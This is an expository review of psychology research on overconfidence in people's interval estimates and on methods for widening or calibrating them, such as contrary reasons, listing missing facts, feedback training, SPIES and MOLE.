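# Reducing overconfidence in estimates: contrary reasons, SPIES and other ways of eliciting intervals

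## What is wrong with people's intervals, and what would count as an improvement?

An interval estimate gives a range for an unknown quantity instead of a single figure, such as inflation of between 3% and 5% next year or a train arrival between 5:00 and 5:30. Planners, engineers and forecasters often attach a probability to the range, and psychologists have studied such ranges since the late 1960s. Researchers usually ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, then check whether it does. The ranges are mostly too narrow, which can be expensive. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) retells the case of an American manufacturer that planned a new factory's capacity from its marketing staff's range of likely sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

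Psychologists call this overprecision, which means being too sure that one's estimate is near the truth. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, used examples from a ten-question quiz to distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated her performance. A student who believes she came top when half the class beat her has ranked herself too high, or "overplaced" herself. A student can be overprecise without making either mistake, for example by being far too sure that she did badly. Researchers still use this distinction, for instance in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025).

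Researchers study intervals partly because the most popular test of overconfidence mixes up two of the three kinds of overconfidence. In that test, people choose between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and say how likely they are to be right. Someone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time has both overestimated her score and been too sure of her knowledge. Moore and Healy point out that with two options, nobody can do one without the other. Asking for a range around a number separates the two more cleanly.

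### How far off the intervals are

A 90% interval is a range that the judge is 90% sure contains the true value. Its width is the upper end minus the lower end. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and for 90% intervals it should be 90%. A single miss doesn't prove that the judge is overconfident, because one in ten 90% intervals should miss.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the judge is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a way to measure it. Answers are grouped by stated probability, the gap between that probability and the share that were right is squared, and the squares are averaged, with larger groups given more weight. A score of zero is perfect. A judge whose 90% intervals contain the true value half the time scores (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16. Squaring hides the direction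 of the error, so a judge whose 90% intervals always contain the true value scores 0.01, and the score alone doesn't show that her intervals were too wide.

In practice, people's intervals are nearly always too narrow. Moore and Healy put the usual hit rate of 90% intervals below 50%, and McKenzie and colleagues, citing a longer list of studies, put it between 30% and 60%. In a typical experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals 40 questions about the university and the industry. They told the students to expect about four misses. Hit rates were 41% on questions that asked for a percentage and 39% on questions that asked for a quantity, or about 24 misses in 40.

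People give intervals that are too narrow even when asked to be nearly certain. Lichtenstein and colleagues collected studies in which people gave the 1st and 99th fractiles of a quantity, the values they thought the truth had a 1% and a 99% chance of falling below. Only 2% of true values should fall outside this range, but in most of the studies 20% to 50% did. One early experiment asked some participants for the minimum and maximum possible values, and 47% of true values still fell outside. In another, 31 people received long runs of historical data with each question, such as eight years of quarterly consumer prices, and 42% of true values fell outside their 98% ranges. They would have had no misses on 11 of the 14 questions if they had copied the lowest and highest figures they were given.

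Weather forecasters are the best-known exceptions. In two experiments, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and the ranges missed 27% and 21% of the time. But a different group of forecasters did poorly on a similar task, and Lichtenstein and colleagues could not say whether the good results came from training, experience, the instructions or how easy the next day's temperature is to forecast.

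If a judge's central guesses are unbiased and her errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a nominal 90% interval that contains the truth only half the time must be made about 2.44 times as wide. A range that contains the truth half the time extends 0.674σ to either side of the guess, while one that contains it 90% of the time extends 1.645σ, and 1.645/0.674 is about 2.44. On the same assumptions, a hit rate of 60% requires a factor of 1.95, the 41% hit rate in the San Diego experiment requires about 3, and a hit rate of 30% requires more than 4. Soll and Klayman (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found a similar factor in their data. Some of their judges' intervals were only 40% as wide as good calibration required, so they would have to be 2.5 times as wide.

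The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical fix like multiplying everyone's ranges by 2.44 will work consistently, because the problem is psychological. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites an experiment by Budescu and Du that supports his doubt. In it, 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. Multiplying all three by a factor large enough to correct the 90% intervals would have made the 70% intervals too wide and the 50% intervals even wider.

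### Why a wider interval is not always a better one

Hit rate can't be the only measure of improvement, because people could raise it just by giving very wide ranges. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, by Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, gives the example of saying that the population of the United Kingdom is between 1 million and 1 billion, which is certainly true but uninformative. The paper also describes how someone answering ten questions could get a hit rate of exactly 90%, and so a perfect calibration score of zero, by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is sure to miss.

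So a measure of success has to count width against the judge as well as misses. Statisticians have one, the interval score. For a 90% interval it is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the truth falls outside the interval),

where the second term is zero if the interval contains the truth, and lower is better. Take two forecasts of a day's high temperature in degrees Fahrenheit:

| Interval | Width | Score if the truth is 33 | Score if the truth is 45 |
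|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40 | 15 | 15 | 15 + 20 × 5 = 115 |
| 15–54 | 39 | 39 | 39 |

The narrow forecast does clearly better than the wide one when it contains the actual temperature, but much worse when it misses by five degrees. If these were the only two possible temperatures, the wide forecast would be the better choice whenever the chance of 45 degrees was above 24%.

The penalty of 20 points per degree is chosen so that a judge gets her lowest expected score by giving an honest 90% interval. Raising the upper end by one degree adds one point for certain and saves 20 points if the truth lies beyond the new end. This lowers her expected score if she thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so she does best by putting the two ends at her own 5th and 95th fractiles.

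In the normal case, an interval that hits half the time has an average score of about 7.3σ. Widening it by the full factor of 2.44 lowers the average to about 4.1σ, the lowest possible for those guesses. Widening it further raises the average again, to 7.3σ at roughly 5.4 times the original width, even though the interval then almost never misses.

A miss is not always a failure on this measure, which fits how people judge estimates in ordinary life. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's selling price, one of 480,000 to 520,000 dollars and one of 200,000 to 800,000. If the house sells for 525,000, the first estimate misses and the second hits, yet they suspect that many people would still prefer the first. The interval score agrees with those people: 140,000 for the narrow range against 600,000 for the wide one. (The score comes in the units of the quantity, so a quiz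 that mixes river lengths with birth years needs some rescaling before anyone can average the results.)

### The range, the central guess and the certainty

A low hit rate alone doesn't show whether a judge's ranges are too narrow or her guesses too inaccurate. In the normal example, she could reach 90% by making her ranges 2.44 times as wide, or by keeping their widths the same and cutting her typical error to 41% of what it was. Likewise, a method that raises hit rates may have changed the range that people report, the accuracy of the guess in the middle of it, or how sure they actually are.

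In the San Diego experiment, the first two worked against each other. Each group was expert on one set of questions and ignorant of the other. On the percentage questions, the experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but the intervals were also narrower, which lowered it. Experts hit 44% of the time and novices 41%, not a reliable difference. The hit rates alone don't show that the experts' ranges were both more accurate and more informative. On the quantity questions, the experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their ranges were not narrower, and their hit rate was somewhat higher than the novices', 43% against 36%.

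Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, changed people's central guesses by telling some of them the true median. They asked 594 people online about things like the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a given city. Participants spread probability over a set of ranges that covered every possible answer. The experimenters measured how concentrated each person's probabilities were, on a scale where 0 means equal probability for every range and 1 means everything on one. Average concentration barely differed, at 0.437 without the median and 0.433 with it, but the concentration that people's accuracy justified rose from 0.212 to 0.266. Overprecision therefore shrank without people spreading their probabilities noticeably wider.

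"Too narrow" therefore has to mean too narrow for what the judge knows. *Wide of the Mark*, an earlier study by Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), asked people about chance events with known odds, such as where a ball lands after bouncing down through rows of pegs. People's distributions were wider than the real ones, yet their intervals still missed too often. Soll and colleagues explain that a judge has to allow both for the scatter of the outcomes and for the chance that she is wrong about where they are centred. People can overestimate the scatter and still give intervals too narrow to cover both.

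Certainty is the hardest of the three to measure, because the reported range does not show it directly. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals and afterwards put the chance that those intervals contained the truth much lower, for example at 50%. If they believed this all along, their ranges were too narrow for 90% intervals, but their certainty was not far wrong. Perhaps they had treated "90%" as a looser standard than the experimenter meant.

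That cannot be the full explanation, since overprecision also appears when nobody asks for an interval. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, inferred certainty from behaviour. When guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, people should shift their guesses upward, and the less sure they are, the larger the shift should be. Participants shifted less than their actual knowledge warranted. Lichtenstein and colleagues report an older and much smaller hint of the same thing. Six people divided quantities into three ranges they considered equally likely, and later chose among bets on those ranges. They strongly preferred the middle range, although the truth tends to fall there less often than it should.

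People do seem to be too sure, and the way the question is asked probably also makes their intervals narrower. A method that produces wider intervals might be reducing people's confidence or offsetting the effect of the question. If it has made them less sure, it should affect more than the intervals it helped them produce. For example, they should leave a larger safety margin when a mistake would be serious, or give a wider interval the next time they make an estimate without the method.

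## Does listing reasons against an answer reduce overconfidence, and does training last?

People may be overconfident because they look for reasons to believe the answer they already favour and then stop. If so, asking them for contrary reasons (reasons the answer may be wrong) should make them less sure. This advice is often called "consider the opposite". *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic test of it.

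They asked people to choose between two answers rather than give intervals, and most later researchers did the same. Overconfidence on such questions is the average probability people state minus the share of their answers that are right. Because this measure also counts overestimation, the results apply to intervals only indirectly.

### The 1980 experiments

In their first experiment, Koriat and colleagues gave 73 paid volunteers general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and analysed the answers of 68. For the first ten scored questions, the volunteers just chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more of similar difficulty, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, whether a fact, a vague memory or a gut feeling. They rated the strength of each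 reason from 1 to 7, then chose an answer and gave a probability. This took about three minutes a question.

The second experiment gave 200 volunteers a much lighter task. They answered 30 scored questions without writing reasons. On another 30, they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then gave a probability. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table shows each group's results without and with reasons. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

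| Reasons people listed | Share correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7%* | 9.1 → 2.8* | .022 → .005* |
| One supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | .020 → .018 |
| One contrary | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | .015 → .009* |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | .012 → .006 |

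The full list of reasons reduced the typical gap between stated probability and share correct (the square root of the calibration score) from about 15 points to 7. Average confidence fell by 2.3 points while accuracy rose by 4.0, so nearly two-thirds of the drop in overconfidence came from better answers, though the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself. If the same thing happened with intervals, much of the benefit would be a more accurate central guess, and the range might hardly widen.

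Writing one supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people already think of one. Writing one contrary reason improved calibration, but the fall in overconfidence was small enough to be due to chance. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people neglect evidence against their chosen answer, and that making them look for it helps.

They were surprised that one reason of each kind brought no significant gain, and noticed that the contrary reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones. To check whether the order mattered, they asked another 44 people to write a reason for each answer before choosing, and calibration again did not improve. But the calibration score fell by .006 in both of the last two rows of the table, and the significance tests compared each group only with its own earlier answers. The data therefore don't show that a contrary reason works better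 alone than next to a supporting one.

Some of the improvement could be due to practice, because the ordinary questions always came first. This is a minor concern in the second experiment, where scores showed no trend within either block of 30 questions and the supporting-reason group answered in the same order without improving. The first experiment, which produced by far the larger effect, had no such comparison group. It also required about half an hour of hard thinking, and the second experiment's supporting-reason group is a poor control for that effort because its members wrote one reason per question.

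### Do the contrary reasons themselves matter?

Koriat and colleagues also analyzed the reasons people wrote in the first experiment. Confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of .66) and, less strongly, with the strength of the first reason against the rejected answer (.39). The correlation was zero or close to zero for both kinds of contrary reason, so people were about as confident when they wrote a strong contrary reason as when they wrote a weak one or none.

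This is odd if contrary reasons themselves lower confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to look for them makes people less confident in general, while supporting reasons still decide which answers they feel surest about. That may be right, but it means the search matters more than the reasons people find.

Asking for contrary reasons might also work as a hint. *The Psychology of Confidence*, a 1983 report from Perceptronics, the company where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, considers the possibility that someone who keeps hearing "think of why you might be wrong" will conclude that the experimenter wants lower numbers and give them without feeling less sure. The report plays down this worry because people had ignored much blunter hints, including an instruction to feel free to answer 50% to every question if they were guessing. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein took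 it more seriously in *Categorical Confidence*, writing that the methods that had worked, including contrary reasons and feedback, may have suggested to people how to change their numbers without giving them a better feel for what they knew.

If the rise in accuracy in the first experiment was real, a hint to lower one's numbers is probably not the whole explanation, because such a hint cannot produce better answers. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein tried to avoid giving the hint by not asking for reasons. As Perceptronics describes it, they took questions that offered a single possible answer and added a second one for some participants. This should make people think of alternatives without suggesting that anyone doubts them, and it did reduce overconfidence. In a separate condition they asked for reasons for and against, and performance did not improve, so Lichtenstein, one of the original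 researchers, failed to reproduce the original result.

### Later tests and a rival explanation

Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, name two more papers that did not reproduce the 1980 finding. One is Fischhoff and MacGregor's *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982), in which people predicted events such as elections and sports results. The other is by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992).

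Sieck and colleagues agree with Koriat and colleagues that people neglect something, but disagree about what it is. In Sieck's account, people notice which answer feels more familiar and search memory for an explanation of why it is true. Their confidence depends on how good that explanation seems and how easily it came to mind. They hardly consider the other answer, rather than collecting arguments about it and then discounting them. If so, just getting people to consider each answer separately should help.

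To test this, Sieck and colleagues gave 184 students 30 questions on personal finance, such as which kind of car insurance covers damage to your own car in an accident you caused. Some students rated their confidence in the usual way. Others judged each of the two answers as if it were the only one on the screen, giving it a probability of being true from 0% to 100%. The two figures did not have to add up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled them. For example, a student who gave 90% to collision insurance and 40% to liability insurance would have a final confidence of 90/(90 + 40), or about 69%.

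Separate judgments lowered both confidence and overconfidence but did not significantly change accuracy. In a second experiment with 141 students, some also typed an explanation of why each answer was true. Their overconfidence fell further, and they became underconfident on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

It is hard to tell whether the students had become less sure. The student in the example never says 69%, and might well have said 90% if asked in the usual way. Sieck and colleagues point out that rescaling doesn't always lower confidence, since it raises confidence when the two figures add up to less than 100%. There is also some sign that the method leads people to use knowledge they were not using before. In the first experiment, among students who chose an answer before judging, a more tempting wrong answer lowered confidence by 0.67 standard deviations when they judged the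 answers separately, against 0.15 in the usual format. The difference was much smaller for the same comparison in the second experiment (0.13 against 0.03), though the effect reached 0.40 for students who also wrote explanations.

On the rival account, listing reasons might also fail or even backfire, because people do not store what they know as arguments for and against, and arguments against a favourite answer are especially hard to find. Sieck and colleagues cite Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) as evidence that this difficulty can make people more confident, presumably because they take it as a sign that there is little to be said against their answer. Some people in Koriat and colleagues' study did struggle. The researchers had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the contrary-reason group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, though the improvement in calibration remained significant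 with those people included. It is still unclear how many contrary reasons to ask for, since the difficulty of finding them suggests asking for only one or two, but the best result in 1980 came from asking for all of them.

### Asking what is missing

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns* that people are overconfident partly because they overlook how much they don't know. They accept that people also favour evidence for their chosen answer, and cite work by Hoch from 1985 as further support for this. A missing fact is a reason to be less sure of every answer, even if it doesn't count against the chosen one.

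In their first study, 134 students answered ten questions and, for the first three, listed reasons that made them more confident and reasons that made them less confident. Students whose reasons were more about missing knowledge were less overconfident, but this could be only because unsure people mention gaps in their knowledge. The balance of reasons for and against the chosen answer did not predict overconfidence. Listing reasons had no apparent effect, since overconfidence was about the same on the three questions with reasons as on the seven without. However, the questions differed, and some of the effect of listing reasons could have carried over to the later seven.

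In the second study, Walters and colleagues randomly assigned 254 people to three groups and gave them eight questions with four possible answers each. One group wrote two reasons supporting answers they had rejected. Another listed two things they didn't know that would help them answer, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" on a question about car engines, and the third group wrote nothing.

| What people wrote | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
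|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Two reasons for rejected answers | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Two missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

Reasons for the rejected answers did not lower confidence. They helped people choose better, but the resulting drop in overconfidence was not quite statistically significant. Listing missing facts significantly lowered both confidence and overconfidence.

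The third study had 250 participants and drew its two-answer questions at random from a very large pool, which guards against an unusually tricky set. Listing missing facts cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Listing reasons for the other answer cut it from 4.5 to 3.4, but that drop could be chance, as could the difference between the two methods. Listing reasons lowered confidence slightly and did not improve accuracy, the reverse of the second study. As in the 1980 study, participants answered the unprompted questions first.

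A good method should lower confidence only where people are overconfident. In four subject areas where people were normally overconfident, listing missing facts reduced overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the five others, where people were normally slightly underconfident, the change was only 1.3 points. Listing missing facts therefore seems better than a general instruction to use lower numbers, though the evidence that the effect differed between the two groups of areas is borderline (p = .063).

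Walters and colleagues did not test intervals, but they argue that "consider the alternative" makes no sense for a quantity such as the cost of an advertising campaign, because there is no single alternative, and that asking about missing facts might work better. The first claim seems too strong, because a person can ask why the true value might lie above the interval and why it might lie below it.

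### What people learn from feedback

Feedback shows people how their past probabilities turned out, without changing the question they are asked. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a typical example in which someone who learns she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% confident might start saying 65% instead.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Koriat and colleagues report that, for 12 of these trainees, overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0 and the calibration score fell from .015 to .005. This improvement was roughly as large as the one from listing every reason. Almost all of it came after the first round of feedback. A three-session version showed the same pattern.

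Such quick learning suggests that the trainees found a simple correction, such as "say lower numbers", rather than gradually getting better at sensing what they knew. Sieck and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and others (1987) that fits this explanation. Feedback on a few especially hard questions at the start of a test was enough to reduce overconfidence on the rest, presumably because people then expected more trick questions.

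The training also transferred poorly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found a modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Koriat and colleagues took this as a sign that overconfidence does not come only from trouble expressing feelings of certainty as numbers, since fixing that should help on any topic. A simpler possibility is that a correction learned on one set of questions is too large or too small for an easier or harder set.

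### Does the improvement last?

None of these experiments with contrary reasons, missing facts or separate judgments brought people back on a later day. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper on forecasting tournaments, criticizes Koriat and colleagues, among others, for this. A one-off experiment cannot distinguish a lasting improvement from a prompt's brief effect on people's thinking. In the 1980 experiment, the questions with reasons also came last, so the results don't show whether people would have stayed less confident even on the next question without the prompt.

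In an early retest of feedback training, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 questions to 15 people from their training experiments and 12 untrained people. The trained people had finished either 11 sessions a year earlier or three sessions three to six months earlier. Their average calibration score was .0055, against .0118 for the untrained group (lower is better). The trained group was slightly underconfident, by 2.9 points, while the untrained group was overconfident by 5.7. The trained group also claimed certainty less often, on 9.6% of answers against 22.4%, and was right on 96% of those answers against 85%.

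Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that this apparently lasting effect may be luck. Everyone in the study tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so each group would look well calibrated at some level of difficulty. For the trained group, that was a test on which they got about 63% right, which is close to their scores in both the last training session and the retest. On an easier test, they might have looked worse than the untrained group.

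Trained people were also no better than untrained people at telling easy questions from hard ones. When one set of questions was 20 points easier than another, the trained group's average confidence rose by only about 6 points, and the untrained group's rose by about the same amount. The comparison also has other problems, because the trained people had volunteered to come back and the researchers asked only them to be as well calibrated as possible.

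That request may matter, because people can lower their stated confidence without any training. The same study included eight researchers in the field, who knew that people are usually overconfident. All eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average, and their calibration scores were no better than the untrained group's.

Later studies have followed people for longer in more realistic settings. A 2025 report from the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, describes a forecasting tournament in which an hour of training halved overconfidence about world events, and the effect lasted into the following year. Moore and colleagues (2017) taught forecasters to start from how often similar events happen, average several judgments, use simple models and watch for common biases. Because this training went beyond feedback on calibration and took place in a tournament that ran for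 several years, the study doesn't show how well the effect of an hour's course would last without practice. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice tested a course of under 30 minutes with 153 business students, who made 52 American football forecasts over 11 weeks. The training modestly reduced overconfidence.

All of these long-running tests used probabilities for answers or events. There is less evidence on intervals. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) worked on training people to give probability distributions for unknown quantities by giving several fractiles for each. Perceptronics' summary of the early research on such tasks reports that a few studies found people could become somewhat better calibrated with practice, but it mentions no retests months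 later.

According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Kelly and Mandel (2024) found that training intelligence analysts helped overconfident ones on estimation tasks but made underconfident ones even more underconfident on some tasks. Training would have this effect if trainees mainly learned to sound less sure. The finding is a reason to measure people's calibration before trying to correct it.

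## Do people give better intervals when the question is put differently?

To get the same interval, researchers can ask for the whole range at once, ask for each end separately, or propose a range and ask how likely it is to contain the truth. People's answers differ between these methods, which wouldn't happen if their beliefs were settled, and some wordings produce much higher hit rates than others.

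### Asking for each end separately

In the usual format, the judge gives two dates and says she is 80% sure that an event happened between them. Soll and Klayman compared this with a version that splits the question in two. As described in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015), the judge gives a date she is 90% sure the event came after, then a date she is 90% sure it came before. These are her 10th and 90th fractiles, so 80% of her probability lies between them. A third version also asks for the median, the date she thinks the event is equally likely to fall before or after.

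Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment in which people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a range, and 57% of the time when they gave the two ends separately. Soll and Klayman suggested that each separate question makes people search their memory again, so their answers draw on more of what they know. If errors are normally distributed and the central guesses were equally accurate, the intervals from separate questions must have been about 1.55 times as wide as the ranges. They would have to be widened by a further factor of about 1.6 to reach 80%.

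Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, asked one group for full ranges, a second for only lower limits and a third for only upper limits. The separate limits were farther apart than the limits of the full ranges. This fits the memory explanation, but another possible explanation is that people who give only one limit never see how wide, and so how unhelpful, the range has become. Ranges also widened when the researchers asked for improbably low and high values, which makes people think about what to exclude.

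### Letting the judge choose the confidence level

Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people gave ranges of about the same width whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. The "90%" ranges that people later rated at only about 50% contained the true value even less often than that, so people were overconfident even by their own later figure. Soll and colleagues similarly found that people who spread probability over a set of ranges knew that they lacked knowledge, but did not spread the probability widely enough to reflect it.

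Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people who give a range are trading accuracy against informativeness. If so, they may give narrow ranges more because they want to be useful than because they feel certain. Paying people for honest ranges would help to test this, but a commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* notes that most interval studies do not use payments designed to reward honesty.

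If people pick an interval's width first and pay little attention to the requested confidence level, it makes sense to let them pick the width and then ask how sure they are. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step question that does this. Judges give the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth.

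Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts on public health or ecology. On average, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. This was better than in previous studies, though those used different judges and questions. In the second and third studies, the four-step question reduced overconfidence more than a version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The estimated difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but with so few experts it could be anything from almost nothing (0.04) to very large (1.18).

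Since each judge picks her own confidence level, researchers have to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose a judge's best guess is 30 and she is 60% sure of a range of 20 to 40. The usual rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives an 80% interval of roughly 17 to 43. This stretches the range too little if her beliefs follow a normal distribution, because going from 60% to 80% then takes a factor of 1.52 rather than 1.33. Even a perfectly calibrated judge's converted intervals would contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

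In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel and colleagues applied this rule to the answers of 550 people online. The questions asked for percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. On average, people gave ranges about 42 points wide and were about 74% sure of them. After conversion to 80%, the hit rates in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%. At 74% confidence, the faulty rule accounts for only about two points of the shortfall from 80%, so most of it is real overprecision.

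These experiments mainly tested the order of the steps. Advocates of the four-step question put the range first because they worry that people who start from a best guess will stay too close to it. The order did not significantly affect the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or the converted hit rates. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, with an average error of about 20 points instead of 22. Soll and Klayman had also found that hit rates did not depend on when people gave the median, though an earlier study by Block and Harper found better calibration when people wrote down a best guess first.

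These methods don't require the judge to become less sure. She can give the same range as before with a more accurate probability attached, and a wider interval can then be calculated from the two.

### Judging a range instead of producing one

People can be given a confidence level and asked for a range (interval production), or given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the true value (interval evaluation). Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that the overconfidence in intervals people produced almost disappeared when people evaluated the same intervals.

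One explanation is that people can hold only a few relevant facts in mind at a time. Suppose someone has to estimate the population of an unfamiliar city and can think of four similar ones. If she answers with the range from the smallest to the largest of the four, a fifth such city has only a 3 in 5 chance of falling inside it. She would need to remember 19 cities to reach 90%. If she is instead given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the answer, she can count how many of her four cities fall inside it. That share is a rough estimate of the probability, but on average it is neither too high nor too low. Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, list limited memory among several explanations of overconfidence and consider the evidence for all of them weak.

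On this account, evaluating a range should help much less when the judge made it herself, because all four of the cities she remembers are already inside it. An experiment in Welsh and Begg's *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (2018) fits this prediction. Students gave a minimum and maximum for the number of circles in a picture, then rated how sure they were of their own ranges. On average they were about 75% sure, but the ranges contained the true number less than 30% of the time.

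Winman and colleagues also developed an adaptive procedure based on interval evaluation. The judge is shown a range and gives the probability that it contains the true value. If she says 60% and the target is 90%, she is shown a wider range, and this continues until her answer matches the target. Ferretti and colleagues report that the procedure led to less overconfidence than asking for intervals directly.

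The judge never has to turn a confidence level into a width, which is the step people seem to handle badly. But she also gets no practice at it, so there is little reason to expect the intervals she later produces unaided to improve. SPIES extends evaluation to a set of ranges that cover every possible outcome, and Haran found that it gave higher hit rates than either ordinary 90% intervals or separate 5th and 95th fractiles.

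### Choosing between pairs of values

In more-or-less elicitation (MOLE), which Welsh and Begg developed with oil companies in mind, the judge compares values instead of supplying them. A computer starts with a very wide range and draws two values from it at random. The judge says which is closer to the truth and how sure she is, from 50% to 100%. If she picks 100 over 200 and is completely sure, the computer discards everything above 150, the midpoint. After ten rounds, the values that remain are her range. The computer also converts her less certain choices into guesses and averages them to produce a best guess. For example, choosing 200 over 100 with 70% confidence counts as a guess of 170.

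The reasoning is that people who adjust a number tend to stop at the first value that seems possible. Their range therefore ends up too narrow if they work outwards from a best guess, but stays wide if they start with a huge range and cut inwards.

In the circles experiment, the students' own ranges were 72 to 84 circles wide on average, depending on the exact question, while MOLE's were 264 wide and contained the true number about 85% of the time. That result is less impressive than it sounds because every MOLE range started as 0 to 400, and every picture had between 100 and 300 circles. A fixed range of 100 to 300 would have been narrower and always correct, though the students had no way to know that. MOLE's best guesses correlated with the true numbers at .64, while the midpoints of the students' own ranges had almost no relation to them. This suggests that many students were confused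 or not trying, and that their ranges were a weak comparison for MOLE.

Much of the benefit may come from asking repeatedly. In a second experiment, people gave a minimum and maximum ten times for the same picture, and Welsh and Begg combined each person's lowest and highest answers into one range. These ranges contained the true value 69% of the time when the ten attempts came in a row and 89% when 30 other pictures separated them. MOLE's 91% was not reliably better than the 89%, but MOLE took three minutes instead of 17.

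The third experiment used 15 factual questions, with 20 people in each group:

| Method | Hit rate | Average confidence in the range | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, highest and most likely value | 37.3% | 67.3% | 30.0 |
| The same, then imagining that the range had missed | 38.7% | 64.7% | 26.0 |
| MOLE | 72.0% | 85.7% | 13.7 |

The middle group did something close to looking for contrary reasons. After giving a range, they imagined that the true value was outside it, decided whether it was more likely to be above or below, and revised the range. Their hit rate was almost the same as the first group's, though the method might have worked better if they had been required to write down their reasons.

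MOLE also had a head start. On ten of the questions, the experimenters used the correct answer to set its starting range, which ran from zero to either two or five times that answer. On the five percentage questions, where everyone had the same natural limits of 0 and 100, the gap between confidence and hit rate was 20 points with MOLE and 18 and 25 points with the other methods. MOLE therefore had little advantage on this measure, although its hit rate was still higher. However, MOLE's lead was largest on the questions with the wider starting ranges, where the head start should have helped less. Those questions may just have been harder, and Welsh and Begg call the result inconclusive.

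In their last experiment, 158 oil industry employees forecast prices and weather 7 and 28 days ahead, which avoided this problem because nobody knew the answers yet. MOLE's hit rates were 17 to 27 points higher than when people stated minimums and maximums directly. The experimenters still had to choose the starting ranges. Their range for the silver price in the American sample was so narrow that some people could not have hit the actual price whatever they answered, and Welsh and Begg dropped that question. They did not compare widths in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the extra hits were worth the extra width.

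### Challenging or stretching a finished range

Consultants who elicit estimates from experts often challenge a range after the expert gives it. Ferretti and colleagues tested two such challenges on 110 students in Turin. The students first gave a range they were absolutely sure contained the true value, and then filled in the distribution within it.

Some students then had to say whether they could think of an explanation for a true value below their lowest estimate or above their highest. If they could, they had to move that end of the interval outwards. Others considered a bet in which they would lose 100 euros if the true value lay beyond one end of their interval and win 1 euro otherwise. Turning down the bet implied that they saw more than about a 1% chance of the true value lying beyond that end, so they had to move it outwards too.

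Students revised one or both ends only about a third of the time. The explanations prompted more revisions than the bets, but about half of the true values still fell outside the students' 90% ranges. In their experiment with the circles, Welsh and Begg showed students values far outside the ranges they had given and said that these values came from earlier participants, but hit rates barely changed even after this blunter challenge.

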